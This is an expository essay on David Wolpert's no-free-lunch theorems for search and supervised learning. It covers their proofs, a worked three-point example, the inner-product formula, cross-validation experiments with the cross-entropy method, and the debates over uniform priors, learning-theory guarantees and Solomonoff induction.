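# David Wolpert on what the no-free-lunch theorems really mean

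## The theorems and the essay

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all search algorithms do equally well on average over every possible problem, and so do all learning algorithms. A search algorithm looks for a good solution to a problem by trying candidates one after another, while a learning algorithm predicts new cases from examples. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute proved the first of the theorems in the 1990s. In *What the No Free Lunch Theorems Really Mean*, Wolpert (2012) argued that much of the research that followed had missed their most important implications.

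*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that, averaged over all problems, hill climbing is no better at finding a maximum than hill descending or picking points at random. Hill climbing repeatedly checks the points next to the current one and moves to the highest, while hill descending moves to the lowest. The result is surprising because moving uphill seems like the better way to look for a maximum. Yet some algorithms plainly do work better than others in practice. Researchers have spent decades on the travelling salesman problem (find the shortest round trip through a set of cities), and their programs find shorter routes than random guessing does.

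### The search theorem

A search problem is an objective function f that assigns a value from a set Y to each point in a set X of candidates. The searcher can ask for the value at any point but has no other access to f. Wolpert and Macready take both sets to be finite, which is a minor restriction because a computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits. With |X| points and |Y| possible values, there are |Y| to the power |X| objective functions, a finite but usually vast number.

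A search algorithm is a rule that takes the points sampled so far, together with their values, and picks the next point. It never picks the same point twice. Many real programs do return to old points, because they keep no record of them. How often this happens depends on both the program and the problem, in a way too complicated to filter out, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations. They count all of these, so when hill climbing checks six new neighbours and moves to one, that makes six samples. The definition covers most general-purpose methods, but it leaves out those, such as branch and bound, that use the values of partial solutions.

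The performance measure, Φ, can be any score computed from the values found, such as the best value after m samples. It cannot include running time, so two algorithms may tie under the theorem even though one takes an hour to choose each point and the other takes a millisecond.

The prior, P(f), comes last. It is the probability distribution over the problems an algorithm may face, and it is useful even when someone knows f exactly. Wolpert points out that a person who runs the same program on every travelling salesman problem is behaving as if they knew only what type of problem they had.

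Write E(Φ | f, m, A) for the expected performance of algorithm A on function f after m samples. The theorem is that for any two search algorithms A and B, any m and any performance measure,

Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, B),

where the sum runs over all possible objective functions. No prior appears in it. Dividing the sum by the number of functions gives the expected performance under the uniform prior, which makes every function equally likely, and how much the theorem depends on that prior is a matter of dispute.

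Since the total is fixed, an algorithm that gains on one set of functions must lose the same amount on the rest. People often take this to mean that algorithm A beats algorithm B on as many functions as B beats A. Wolpert and Macready's 1995 technical report also said this, "loosely speaking". But the counts can differ, because one large win can offset several small losses. In the 2012 essay, Wolpert adds that one must weight each win or loss by its size.

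*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) states a stronger form in terms of probability, which implies the one above. If f is drawn at random, with all functions equally likely, the sequence of values an algorithm finds has the same distribution for every algorithm. Every performance measure is computed from that sequence, so its distribution is also the same for every algorithm.

### A proof with eight functions

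There are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points, a, b and c. Each can be written as a string, so 011 is the function with value 0 at a and 1 at b and c. An algorithm succeeds if it finds a 1 within two samples. Algorithm A samples a and then b. Algorithm B samples b and then c. Algorithm C is adaptive. It samples a first, then c if the value at a was 0, or b if it was 1. The table gives the two values that each algorithm finds on each function.

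| Function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 (fails) | 0, 0 (fails) | 0, 0 (fails) |
| 001 | 0, 0 (fails) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 (fails) |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 (fails) | 1, 0 |
| 101 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A fails only on 000 and 001, B only on 000 and 100, and C only on 000 and 010, so each scores 6/8. A beats B on 100, B beats A on 001, and they tie on the other six.

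C gains no advantage from using what it has found. Suppose it finds a 0 at a. Four functions remain possible: 000, 001, 010 and 011. Two of them have a 1 at b and two have a 1 at c, so it makes no difference where C goes next. When all eight functions count equally, the first value carries no information about the others, so no algorithm can gain by responding to it.

The columns also show the stronger form of the theorem. Each contains the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) exactly twice, in a different order. So the tie does not depend on how one defines success. Scores for finding two 1s, or for finding a 0 first, would also be equal.

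The general proof uses the same count. For a given algorithm and sequence of m values, the algorithm's first point is fixed in advance, the first value determines its second point, and so on, so the sequence determines all m points that the algorithm visits. It therefore fixes f at those m points and leaves f free at the other |X| − m. Exactly |Y|^(|X| − m) functions produce that sequence, whichever algorithm is used.

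The count holds only if every sample is at a new point. An algorithm that sampled point a twice would fail on all four functions with a 0 at a and score 4/8, so the definition has to rule out revisits. A random algorithm still scores 6/8, because it amounts to choosing at random among fixed rules that each score 6/8.

Wolpert and Macready extend the result to objective functions that change between samples. Averaged over all the ways the function might change, all algorithms again perform equally well, leaving aside the first sample, which comes before any change. For one kind of change, they need not perform equally. Suppose the points form a ring and the whole function shifts one place along it at every step. An algorithm that moves around the ring in time with the shift gets the same value each time, whatever the function, and other algorithms do not. Here later samples are no longer independent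 of earlier ones, and the counting argument no longer applies.

The theorem also makes calculation easier, because the answer is the same for every algorithm and can be worked out for the simplest one. If the aim is to find a value below some threshold, and a fraction q of the possible values lies above it, then m samples all miss on a fraction q^m of the functions. (In the example, a miss is a 0, q is 1/2 and m is 2, which gives the two failures in eight.) Wolpert and Macready offer this figure as a benchmark. An algorithm whose best value improves no faster than this on a real problem is doing no better than one would expect on a function drawn at random.

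### The learning theorem

In supervised learning, the unknown is a target function f from inputs to outputs. A learning algorithm receives a training set, a fixed list of inputs with their outputs, and returns an estimate of the whole function. Unlike a search algorithm, it does not choose what to look at next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that this picture assumes that learning algorithms are purely data-driven, and they base much of their reply to the theorems on this point.

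The theorem concerns off-training-set error, the algorithm's error on inputs that were not in its training data. Wolpert excludes the training inputs because a lookup table gets every training example right if the data contain no noise, and counting those successes would confuse memorization with prediction. The ban on revisits in search serves the same purpose.

In the example of the eight functions, suppose the training set shows a 0 at a and a 1 at b, and the task is to predict the value at c. Two target functions fit the data, 010 and 011. An algorithm that predicts 0 is right only for the first, and one that predicts 1 is right only for the second, so both have an average error of 1/2. If the training set shows only the value at a, four targets fit, and any prediction for b or for c is right for two of them, so the average error is again 1/2.

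If every target function is equally likely beforehand, then in general all learning algorithms have the same expected off-training-set error. This holds for each training set, not just on average over training sets, so more data do not give any algorithm an advantage.

This version has a condition on the loss function, the rule that sets the penalty for a wrong prediction. The losses across all possible true outputs must have the same total for every prediction. Zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, meets this condition, but squared error does not. If the output can be 0, 1 or 2, the squared errors for a prediction of 1 are 1, 0 and 1, a total of 2, while those for a prediction of 0 are 0, 1 and 4, a total of 5. Someone who knows nothing should then predict the middle value, and algorithms that do so have a lower loss on average.

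Wolpert also reads the theorem as a statement about science. In this reading, the inputs are ways to set up an experiment, the outputs are the results, and the target function is the laws of physics. A learning algorithm is a scientist who turns data into a theory. If one scientist predicts new experiments better than a colleague in some possible universes, the colleague does better in the others, even if all these universes have produced identical data so far. Wolpert mentions David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that past observation gives no reason to infer anything about cases not yet observed, and Martin Sewell's *No Free Lunch Theorems*, a website that collects statements of the results, traces the idea to him.

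The theorem still applies when someone uses the data to choose a method. Practitioners often do this by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the data, train each candidate method on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the held-back part. Someone who always picks from the same list of methods in this way is following one fixed rule for turning training sets into predictions. As Wolpert (2020) observes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, that makes the whole procedure a learning algorithm, so the theorem covers it too.

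### From the first proofs to the essay

Wolpert's main paper on learning, "The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms", appeared in *Neural Computation* in 1996. Cullen Schaffer, working from a preprint, had already made its results widely known in 1994. The same issue carried Wolpert's companion paper, "The *Existence* of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms", so he was writing about the limits of the result from the start. The search theorems appeared in the 1995 technical report and then in the 1997 paper with William Macready.

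That paper became one of the best known in its field. Wolpert counted over 2,500 citations by the spring of 2012 and over 10,000 by the summer of 2020. Some readers ranked the theorems with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, while others thought them trivial. In *No Free Lunch*, their introduction to a reprint of the 1997 paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian call the theorems "absolutely infuriating" and suggest that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they got around the theorems' limits.

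Wolpert's essay is dated 22 May 2012 and first came out as a Santa Fe Institute working paper. According to *David H. Wolpert*, a listing in the computer-science bibliography dblp, it appeared again in December 2013 in *Ubiquity*, an online magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. This version was part of a symposium on evolutionary computation and the processes of life, and the symposium's name precedes the original title. The 2020 chapter keeps much of the text, often word for word, but covers cross-validation at greater length and adds a section on other researchers' proofs that seem to favour one algorithm over another without any assumption about the prior.

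Wolpert says that much of the early research after 1997 was a search for other priors under which all algorithms still tie. In the essay, he treats the tie as secondary. Someone who believes that all objective functions are equally likely must conclude that all search algorithms are equally good, but that conclusion is only as justified as the belief. Wolpert does not hold the belief and denies that the theorems are an argument for it.

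For Wolpert, the main implication is that an algorithm that does better on one set of functions does worse on the rest, whatever one believes about the prior. Someone who prefers hill climbing has to argue that the problems they will meet suit hill climbing. Without that argument, they have no formal ground for choosing it over hill descending. Wolpert supports this with a formula in which performance depends on how well an algorithm fits the distribution of problems. The second half of the title, *How to Improve Search Algorithms*, refers to the practical use of machine learning techniques in search.

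## Wolpert's reading: performance depends on fit to the problems

The search theorem gives every function equal weight, but some problems are more common than others in practice. Wolpert's essay begins with a formula that holds for any weights.

### The inner-product formula

Write d for the sequence of values that algorithm A finds in m samples. The performance measure computes a score from d alone, so the algorithm can affect its score only by making some sequences more likely than others. To find the probability of a sequence, take each objective function in turn, multiply the probability that A finds d on that function by the probability of meeting the function, and add up the results:

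P(d | m, A) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, A) P(f).

This is a standard rule of probability with one assumption added. The last factor should strictly be P(f | m, A), the probability of f given the choice of algorithm. Wolpert replaces it with P(f), because the choice of algorithm does not affect which problem turns up. (It would if an opponent picked the problem after seeing the algorithm.) The same step works for the expected score:

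E(Φ | m, A) = Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A) P(f).

The right-hand side is an inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists of numbers, each with one entry per function. The first list gives A's expected score on each function and the second is the prior, so all the information about the world is in the second list and all the information about the algorithm is in the first. When the inner product is large, Wolpert calls the algorithm "aligned" with the prior (a sense unrelated to AI alignment), meaning that it fits the problems it meets.

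The eight functions on the points a, b and c illustrate this. Algorithm A samples a and then b, B samples b and then c, and each succeeds if it finds a 1. With the functions in order from 000 to 111, A's scores are (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and B's are (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). Algorithm C samples a, then c if it found a 0 or b if it found a 1, and its scores are (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Each algorithm's success rate therefore depends on the prior over the functions.

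| Prior | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight functions equally likely | 6/8 | 6/8 | 6/8 |
| 001 and 011, probability 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 and 110, probability 1/2 each | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 000 and 111, probability 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If only 001 and 011 occur, there is always a 1 at c and never one at a, so B finds a 1 by sampling c, while A wastes a sample on a. If only 100 and 110 occur, there is always a 1 at a and never one at c, so A finds a 1 and B wastes a sample. C succeeds under both priors, but it would always fail if the only function were 010.

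The prior in the last row is far from uniform, since six of the eight functions never occur, yet no algorithm does better than another under it. According to *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), several researchers independently worked out which priors have this effect. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search algorithms tie on every performance measure if and only if functions with the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely. In the example, 001, 010 and 100 must be equally likely, and so must 011, 101 and 110. The functions 000 and 111 have no other arrangements, so they can have any probability.

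Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch...*, stated the condition in terms of what a searcher can learn. Search algorithms tie exactly when, whatever the searcher has seen so far, any given value is equally likely at every unseen point. If the only possible functions on points a, b and c are 000 and 111, finding a 0 at a reveals the entire function but gives no reason to prefer b to c.

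### The geometry, and the travelling salesman

Wolpert and Macready also gave the formula a geometric form. Treat each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per function, which makes eight dimensions in the example. The uniform prior points along the diagonal because its entries are all equal. Each algorithm's list has six 1s and two 0s, as the theorem requires, so all the arrows have the same length, √6, and make the same angle with the diagonal, 30 degrees. They lie on a cone around it. A non-uniform prior usually points off to one side, and the best algorithm for it is the one whose arrow makes the smallest angle with it. (Wolpert and Macready draw the arrows for the probability of one particular sequence of values, but the geometry is the same.)

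In this picture, decades of research on the travelling salesman problem have moved algorithms around the cone, towards the prior that describes the tours researchers care about. Wolpert says only that this has "presumably" happened, since nobody has written that prior down. Ideally, a designer would state a prior and a performance measure and then solve for the best algorithm, but in practice designers rely on informal arguments. Wolpert and Macready admit that even a plausible prior is often hard to state, and that finding the best algorithm for it is often hard too. They mention one exception, a class of statistical models called Markov random fields, which give the prior explicitly.

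The formula is an identity, so no experiment could refute it. It does not explain why any particular travelling salesman program works, but it does mean that an explanation has to include something about the tours as well as the program, for instance that a small change to a good tour usually gives another fairly good one.

### Gains, losses and two misreadings

The theorem itself compares an algorithm's performance on different sets of functions. For any set S of objective functions,

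Σ_(f in S) E(Φ | f, m, A) = constant − Σ_(f not in S) E(Φ | f, m, A),

and the constant is the same for every algorithm. Take S to be the four functions with a 1 at c. B succeeds on all four and A on three. On the other four functions, B succeeds on two and A on three. This trade-off is what Wolpert calls the primary implication of the theorem.

A different scoring rule shows why each win has to be weighted by its size. Suppose a 1 on the first sample earns two points and a 1 on the second earns one. C then beats B on three functions (100, 101 and 110), while B beats C on only two (010 and 011). Yet both algorithms total 12 points over the eight functions, because B wins by two points each time and two of C's three wins are by only one. Someone who only counted wins would wrongly conclude that C was better on average.

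The secondary implication is that all algorithms tie under the uniform prior. Some readers have taken this as the whole content of the theorems and concluded that Wolpert recommends the uniform prior. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, for example, wrote that Wolpert seemed to give it a privileged status. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replied that it is a "category error" to read the theorems as resting on assumptions of this kind. The equal weights are a mathematical tool for isolating what an algorithm can achieve without help from the prior.

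It is also a misreading to say that the theorems do not matter in practice because real problems are not uniformly distributed. Wolpert and Macready agree that no practitioner faces a uniform prior, and Igel and Toussaint proved that a prior chosen at random breaks the tie with probability one. But as the second and third rows of the table show, someone who knows only that the prior is not uniform cannot choose between A and B, because they do not know which of the two it favors. Wolpert also proves that averaging over all possible priors brings back the tie. For Wolpert and Macready, structure in the problems justifies an algorithm only if the designer knows that structure and builds it in, because otherwise a good fit is luck.

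This reply answers critics who don't say how the distribution of problems is non-uniform. But a critic who argues that nearby points usually have similar values, and that hill climbing exploits this, has already done what Wolpert asks.

### Fit in learning

Supervised learning has a similar formula. Let d now be a training set, and let h be the learner's estimate of the target function f. In the simplest case, the probability that the learner's error is c is

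P(c | d) = Σ_f Σ_h P(h | d) P(f | d) M(f, h),

where M(f, h) is 1 if h has an error of c when the truth is f, and 0 otherwise. P(h | d) describes the learning algorithm. P(f | d) is the posterior, the probability of each target once the training set has been taken into account. A learner has to fit the posterior rather than the prior, because it already has its data when it makes its predictions.

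Suppose again that only 000 and 111 occur, and that the training set shows a 0 at a. The posterior probability of 000 is then 1. A learner that expects unseen points to match the seen one makes no errors, and a learner that expects the opposite is always wrong. So a prior under which all search algorithms tie can separate learning algorithms as widely as possible, because knowing that b and c are both 0 is all a learner needs but doesn't help a searcher find a 1.

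Wolpert's account of alignment between the learner and the posterior applies only when the loss function is symmetric, meaning that mistaking 0 for 2 gives the same loss as mistaking 2 for 0. It therefore covers squared error, even though squared error does not meet the condition for learners to tie.

Wolpert uses the learning theorem to argue that when nobody can write down the prior, a track record can't replace it. He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each design search algorithms, and supposes that Smith's have usually done better. One learning rule predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones will win from now on. Both rules are learning algorithms, so without an assumption about the prior, neither has an advantage on new problems, even if Jones always submits random search.

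### From learning to search

Wolpert takes the existence of both theorems as a sign that search and learning are closely related. The relation is exact for one family of search algorithms, and he uses it in the second half of the essay.

A conventional search algorithm picks its next point directly. In Monte Carlo optimization, the algorithm chooses a probability distribution q over points and draws the next point from it. In the simplest version, when the aim is to find low values of f, the algorithm uses the data so far to choose a q for which Σ_x q(x) f(x), the average of f over points drawn from q, is expected to be low. It draws a point, evaluates f there, adds the result to the data and chooses a new q. Genetic algorithms and simulated annealing also draw points at random, but they leave the distribution implicit.

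Because f is unknown, the algorithm has to estimate this average from the points it has sampled. Similarly, a learner has to find the predictor with the lowest average error over all cases using only the cases in the training set. Wolpert and Rajnarayan (2007) proved in *Parametric Learning and Monte Carlo Optimization* that the two problems are mathematically identical. In both, the task is to find the parameters that minimize an integral, using only samples of the quantity inside it. Wolpert calls this correspondence a dictionary between the fields.

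| Learning | Monte Carlo optimization |
|---|---|
| Training set | Points sampled so far, with their values |
| Hypothesis | Distribution q for the next sample |
| Average error of the hypothesis | Average value of f under q |
| Regularization constant (how strongly to penalize complicated hypotheses) | Temperature (how widely to spread the next samples) |

Overfitting also has a counterpart in search. A learner with few examples may fit chance features of those examples instead of the underlying pattern, and a search algorithm with few samples may likewise concentrate q around a point that was merely the best of a poor batch. Machine learning has many remedies for overfitting, including cross-validation, bagging (training on many resampled versions of the data and averaging the results) and stacking (learning how best to combine several models). Each of them can be translated, using the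 dictionary, into a technique for search.

The identity covers a single choice of q. A search algorithm also uses q to choose its data for the next step, whereas in most learning theory the data are given. Rajnarayan and Wolpert (2008) acknowledge this gap in *Bias-Variance Techniques for Monte Carlo Optimization* but do not resolve it.

### Cross-validation without new samples

Wolpert and Rajnarayan tried the idea on the cross-entropy method, a form of Monte Carlo optimization. The method draws a batch of points from a broad distribution, usually a bell curve in several dimensions, and evaluates f at each. It keeps the best few per cent, called the elite samples, refits the distribution to them, and draws another batch. Over many rounds, the distribution concentrates around a minimum.

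Much depends on the size of the elite share. If it is too large, the method converges slowly. If it is too small, the distribution can collapse early around a point that is not even a local minimum. Users normally fix the share in advance and keep it for the whole run. Wolpert and Rajnarayan (2013), in *Using Machine Learning to Improve Stochastic Optimization*, choose it afresh at each round by cross-validation:

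1. Split the points sampled so far into two parts, one for fitting and one held back.
2. For each candidate share (5, 10 or 15 per cent), fit a new distribution to the elite samples in the first part.
3. Use the held-back points to estimate the average value of f under each new distribution.
4. Repeat with different splits, and choose the share with the best average estimate.
5. Refit the distribution to all the data with that share, and draw the next points from it.

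The third step needs the most care because the held-back points came from earlier distributions, not the new one. The method corrects for this by importance sampling, which weights each value by how much more or less likely the new distribution is to produce that point. A point that is twice as likely under the new distribution counts double. The algorithm therefore needs no new samples of f, but it does need more computing time, which is not counted in the experiments or the theorem.

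### What the experiments found

The 2013 paper compares the tuned method with fixed settings on nine test functions of 4 to 8 dimensions. Many of these are hard for methods that only move downhill, for instance because the worst local minimum attracts searches from the widest area. In every experiment, over runs of up to 10,000 evaluations, the tuned version found values at least as good as the best fixed version did, and in many cases significantly better ones.

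The results in the longer 2008 report, which lists eight functions, are more mixed. Rajnarayan and Wolpert ran each version 100 times per function, with the same starting samples for every version in a given trial. Most of the clear gains came early in the runs. On the Hougen function, every version eventually reached the minimum, so tuning saved time but did not improve the final result. On the Rosenbrock function, a long curved valley, every version did very poorly. On the six-dimensional Hartmann function, tuning improved the median result by many orders of magnitude but made no visible difference to the mean. A few bad runs can dominate a mean, so tuning may greatly improve the typical run without improving the worst ones.

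Chaudhuri, Wolpert and Tracey (2016), in *Stochastic Optimization and Machine Learning*, returned to the Hartmann function with 100 trials and candidate shares of 2, 5, 10 and 15 per cent. The tuned method's median distance from the true minimum was about seven orders of magnitude smaller than with any fixed share. They report only medians. Some of the gain may also come from extra data, because the tuned method reuses every earlier sample, while the original cross-entropy method fits only the latest batch. Chaudhuri and colleagues do have separate evidence that changing the share during a run helps, since the method did best with all four candidates available, including one that performed badly when used throughout.

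None of these experiments compares the tuned method with the best search algorithms of other kinds, and Wolpert and Rajnarayan said so of their 2007 tests. They ran those tests on "toy domains" to see whether the dictionary worked at all, and the results are good evidence that it does.

Wolpert concedes that the experiments provide no formal justification for tuning by cross-validation. A search algorithm that tunes itself this way is still a rule for picking the next point, so averaged over all functions it does no better than random search, or than a version that always picks the share with the worst estimate. Cross-validation is useful only if the values at held-back points help predict values elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for test functions with simple formulas but false for a function drawn at random. By Wolpert's formula, the experiments show that the tuned method fits a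 handful of standard test functions better than fixed settings do. Whether the advantage extends to other problems depends on how much they resemble those functions, and Wolpert and Macready warned in 1997 against generalizing from a few sample problems.

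## Do the theorems depend on treating all problems as equally likely?

The no-free-lunch theorems count every function once, which critics say amounts to assuming a uniform prior. Wolpert's main reply is a further theorem in which the prior varies.

### Averaging over all priors

In the example with three points and eight functions, a prior is a list of eight probabilities that add up to 1. There are infinitely many such lists. Some put all the weight on one function, one spreads it evenly, and most are lopsided. The theorem is that if you average an algorithm's expected score over all these lists, counting every list equally, the result is the same for every algorithm.

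Wolpert proves it in two steps. Under a prior π, the expected score is Σ_f π(f) E(Φ | f, m, A). Only π(f) changes from one prior to the next, so averaging over priors just replaces each π(f) with its average. That average must be the same for every function, because for each prior that favors 001 over 110 there is another with the two probabilities swapped. In the example it is 1/8, and the averaged score is

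Σ_f (1/8) E(Φ | f, m, A),

which is 6/8 for algorithms A, B and C alike. An algorithm that beats another on one set of priors therefore does correspondingly worse on the rest.

As Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount, Wolpert used this result in 1996 to argue that the uniform prior is "the average case" and not a pathological one.

Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that averaging over priors just assumes a uniform prior over the priors themselves. The mathematics supports this objection, because in the second step of Wolpert's proof the average prior is uniform and only that average affects the score. Sterkenburg and Grünwald had already made the same objection, that anyone who doubts that all functions deserve equal weight can also doubt that all priors do.

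Wolpert's tie comes from counting all possible priors equally, not just from letting the prior vary. Suppose instead that the values at a, b and c are independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and that every bias is equally likely. This is also an average over many priors, but it gives 000 a probability of 1/4 and 001 only 1/12. After 0s at a and b, the probability of a 0 at c is 3/4, so a learner that predicts another 0 beats one that predicts a 1.

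The coin example uses a frequency-uniform prior, under which the number of 1s is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Wolpert attributes this prior to Schurz and objects that statistical physics relies on a uniform distribution over patterns, not frequencies. Schurz denies having held it and attributes it to followers of Laplace. He says that his own approach, meta-induction, does not depend on any particular prior. He adds that the physics is irrelevant because the Laplaceans' prior describes what someone should believe before seeing evidence, not how physical systems behave.

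This is part of a wider disagreement about what a prior is. Schurz means a rational degree of belief, whereas Wolpert usually means the distribution the problems actually come from. The routes a delivery firm plans in a year have such a distribution. It is less clear what it would mean for the laws of physics to have one, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to suppose they do.

Schurz calls the uniform prior "induction-hostile" because under it no amount of data changes the odds on the next case. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a paper on the limits of learning from passively collected data, uses the same term for a universe about which we assume nothing. Wolpert replies that this is irrelevant because the equal weights are only a tool for comparing algorithms, not a belief about the world.

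Both sides accept the arithmetic, and that an algorithm's gains on some functions mean losses on others. They disagree about what someone without a prior may conclude. Wolpert concludes that there is no assumption-free reason to choose one algorithm over another. Schurz holds that calling the gains and losses equal already assumes something about how much each possible world matters.

Schurz is right about the word "equal", because without weights on the problems, two algorithms that each do better on some of them are unranked, not equally good. But the lack of a ranking is enough to support Wolpert's practical demand that people say why their problems suit their algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a version of the theorem that needs no weights: every learning algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

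### Cross-validation and its opposite

Given the same methods and held-back data, cross-validation picks the method that predicted best, and anti-cross-validation picks the one that predicted worst. The learning theorem covers both procedures, so they perform equally well on average over all target functions. Wolpert uses this comparison to test the idea that cross-validation avoids the need for a prior because it uses data to choose a method.

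Wolpert works through a case with two candidate methods and outputs of 0 or 1. For every unseen input, the majority learner predicts the output that was more common in the training set, and the anti-majority learner predicts the less common one. Suppose first that the target is always 0 or always 1, with equal probability. The majority learner then gets every held-back example right and the anti-majority learner gets every one wrong. Cross-validation therefore picks the majority learner and makes no errors on new inputs, while anti-cross-validation picks the anti-majority learner and is always wrong.

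Since anti-cross-validation has an average error of 1/2 over all functions, it must do better than 1/2 under some other prior. The two learners that the procedures choose between always make opposite predictions, so, ties aside, cross-validation is right exactly when anti-cross-validation is wrong. Cross-validation must therefore do worse than a coin toss under that prior.

Wolpert proves only that such a prior exists, but we can construct one with four points. Suppose the first three are the training set and the only possible functions are 0001 and 1110. The three training outputs agree, so the majority learner predicts each of them correctly from the other two. Cross-validation therefore picks the majority learner and gets the fourth point wrong, while anti-cross-validation gets it right. Someone who has seen 0, 0 and 0 cannot tell from the data alone whether the function is 0000 or 0001.

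Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation resembles the scientific method, in which researchers judge theories by data gathered after the theories were proposed. Researchers argue about almost every other preference in machine learning, such as those for smooth functions or short descriptions. But Wolpert observes that "nobody debates" the prior implicit in out-of-sample testing, even though nobody has formalized it. A formal version would have to relate the distribution of problems to the list of candidate methods, because the success of cross-validation depends on both.

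Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that success on past problems cannot justify cross-validation. Suppose someone faces a series of prediction problems and learns the complete answers to the first few. Across all the ways the series could continue, every possible function is the answer to the next problem equally often. The proof treats the whole series as one large learning problem and uses the same counting argument as before.

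They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes its own function on the numbers 0 to 18. Every day the environment presents a number, and only the creatures whose function returns that number survive. After the environment presents 4, 8 and 11, all survivors handle those three correctly. But if the original functions were uniformly random, only one survivor in 19 handles a new number correctly, the same share as on the first day. Unless some functions were already more common in the starting population, selection doesn't produce creatures that generalize. Ebtekar and colleagues think that real chemistry did make some functions more common, because simple molecular machines form more often than complicated ones.

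### Guarantees from learning theory

Many proofs in learning theory seem to favor one algorithm without assuming any prior. A standard example concerns empirical risk minimization, which takes a list of candidate classifiers (rules that assign labels to inputs) and picks the one with the fewest errors on the training set. If the list has k classifiers and the n training examples are drawn independently from one source, the expected error of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best on the list by at most √(log k / 2n), whatever the source. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 0.019. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee.

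Wolpert makes two objections. First, such proofs fix the target function and average over the training sets it might produce, whereas a practitioner has one known training set and an unknown target. Second, the proofs count errors on all inputs, including those in the training set. Researchers often reply that this makes no difference when the training set is a tiny part of the input space. Wolpert answers that, however large the space, turning such a result into one about off-training-set error given the data requires an assumption about the prior.

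Suppose a guess at the target, made before any data arrive, turns out to be right on 1,000 random examples in a row. Under the uniform prior, its expected error on unseen inputs is still 1/2, because almost every function agrees with the guess on about half of all inputs, which makes the perfect run a fluke. For any given target, a guess's error rate on a large sample is probably close to its true error rate. This limits how often flukes occur, but judging whether a particular run was a fluke takes a prior.

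Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the second objection matters little in practice. If inputs have 40 yes-or-no features and are drawn uniformly, then with fewer than a million examples the two kinds of error differ by less than about one in a million. They instead reconcile the theorem with the guarantees by pointing out that, under the uniform prior, the best and worst classifiers on the list both have an error close to 1/2, so it hardly matters which one a method picks.

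They also consider the opposite method, which picks the classifier with the most training errors. By the same mathematics, this method's expected error is within 0.019 of that of the worst classifier on the list. So although the two methods' averages tie, the opposite method can beat the standard one by at most 0.038, while the standard one can beat it by nearly 1. Anti-cross-validation could win outright in the four-point example because the three training points were fixed in advance, not drawn at random.

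Sterkenburg and Grünwald mainly argue that the theorem applies to data-only algorithms, which turn a training set into predictions with no other input. But many standard methods are model-dependent, meaning that the user must also supply assumptions about the problem at hand, such as the list of classifiers in empirical risk minimization or the prior in Bayesian learning. On this view, justifying empirical risk minimization requires showing that it makes good use of whatever model it receives, which the guarantee does, and not that the universe suits it.

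Once a method is combined with a particular model, it is again a data-only rule, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that every such rule fails somewhere. They also concede that their argument doesn't justify the choice of model or the assumption that the examples are independent draws from one source. Defending either leads back to Hume's problem. The distinction also fits deep learning poorly, because a large neural network can represent almost any function and the training procedure favors some solutions over others. Their argument is a good answer to the claim that cross-validation is no better justified than its opposite, but it doesn't establish which candidates cross-validation should choose from.

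### A prior for every problem

Some researchers have proposed a universal prior, as in Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. In reply to an earlier argument of this kind, Wolpert said that preferring short programs is an assumption about the prior like any other, and so is consistent with the theorems.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that a preference for simplicity is an assumption, and that the length of a program depends on the programming language, so any prior can pass for such a preference. They defend short programs as accessible, meaning that someone could find them from the information available. A predictor with next year's share prices written into its code would beat every rival, but nobody can write it. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, a predictor can outdo their version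 of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that the predictor's code contains extra information about the data. They claim only that no realistic alternative will do much better than their method, not that their method will predict well.

This is also their answer to Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that machine learning generalizes broadly because real data and learning models both tend toward low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues agree but ask what the complexity is relative to, and why a bias toward low complexity that has worked so far should keep working.

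Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, is more sceptical. No computer can run the method, and an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam rules out a computable substitute that learns every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always adding a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The predictor never settles on the right answers, but the sequence is computable, so some other program predicts it perfectly. Putnam's argument reaches a no-free-lunch conclusion without averaging over anything. Sterkenburg adds that supposing nature produces only computable patterns is also an inductive assumption.

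### Head-to-head comparisons and meta-induction

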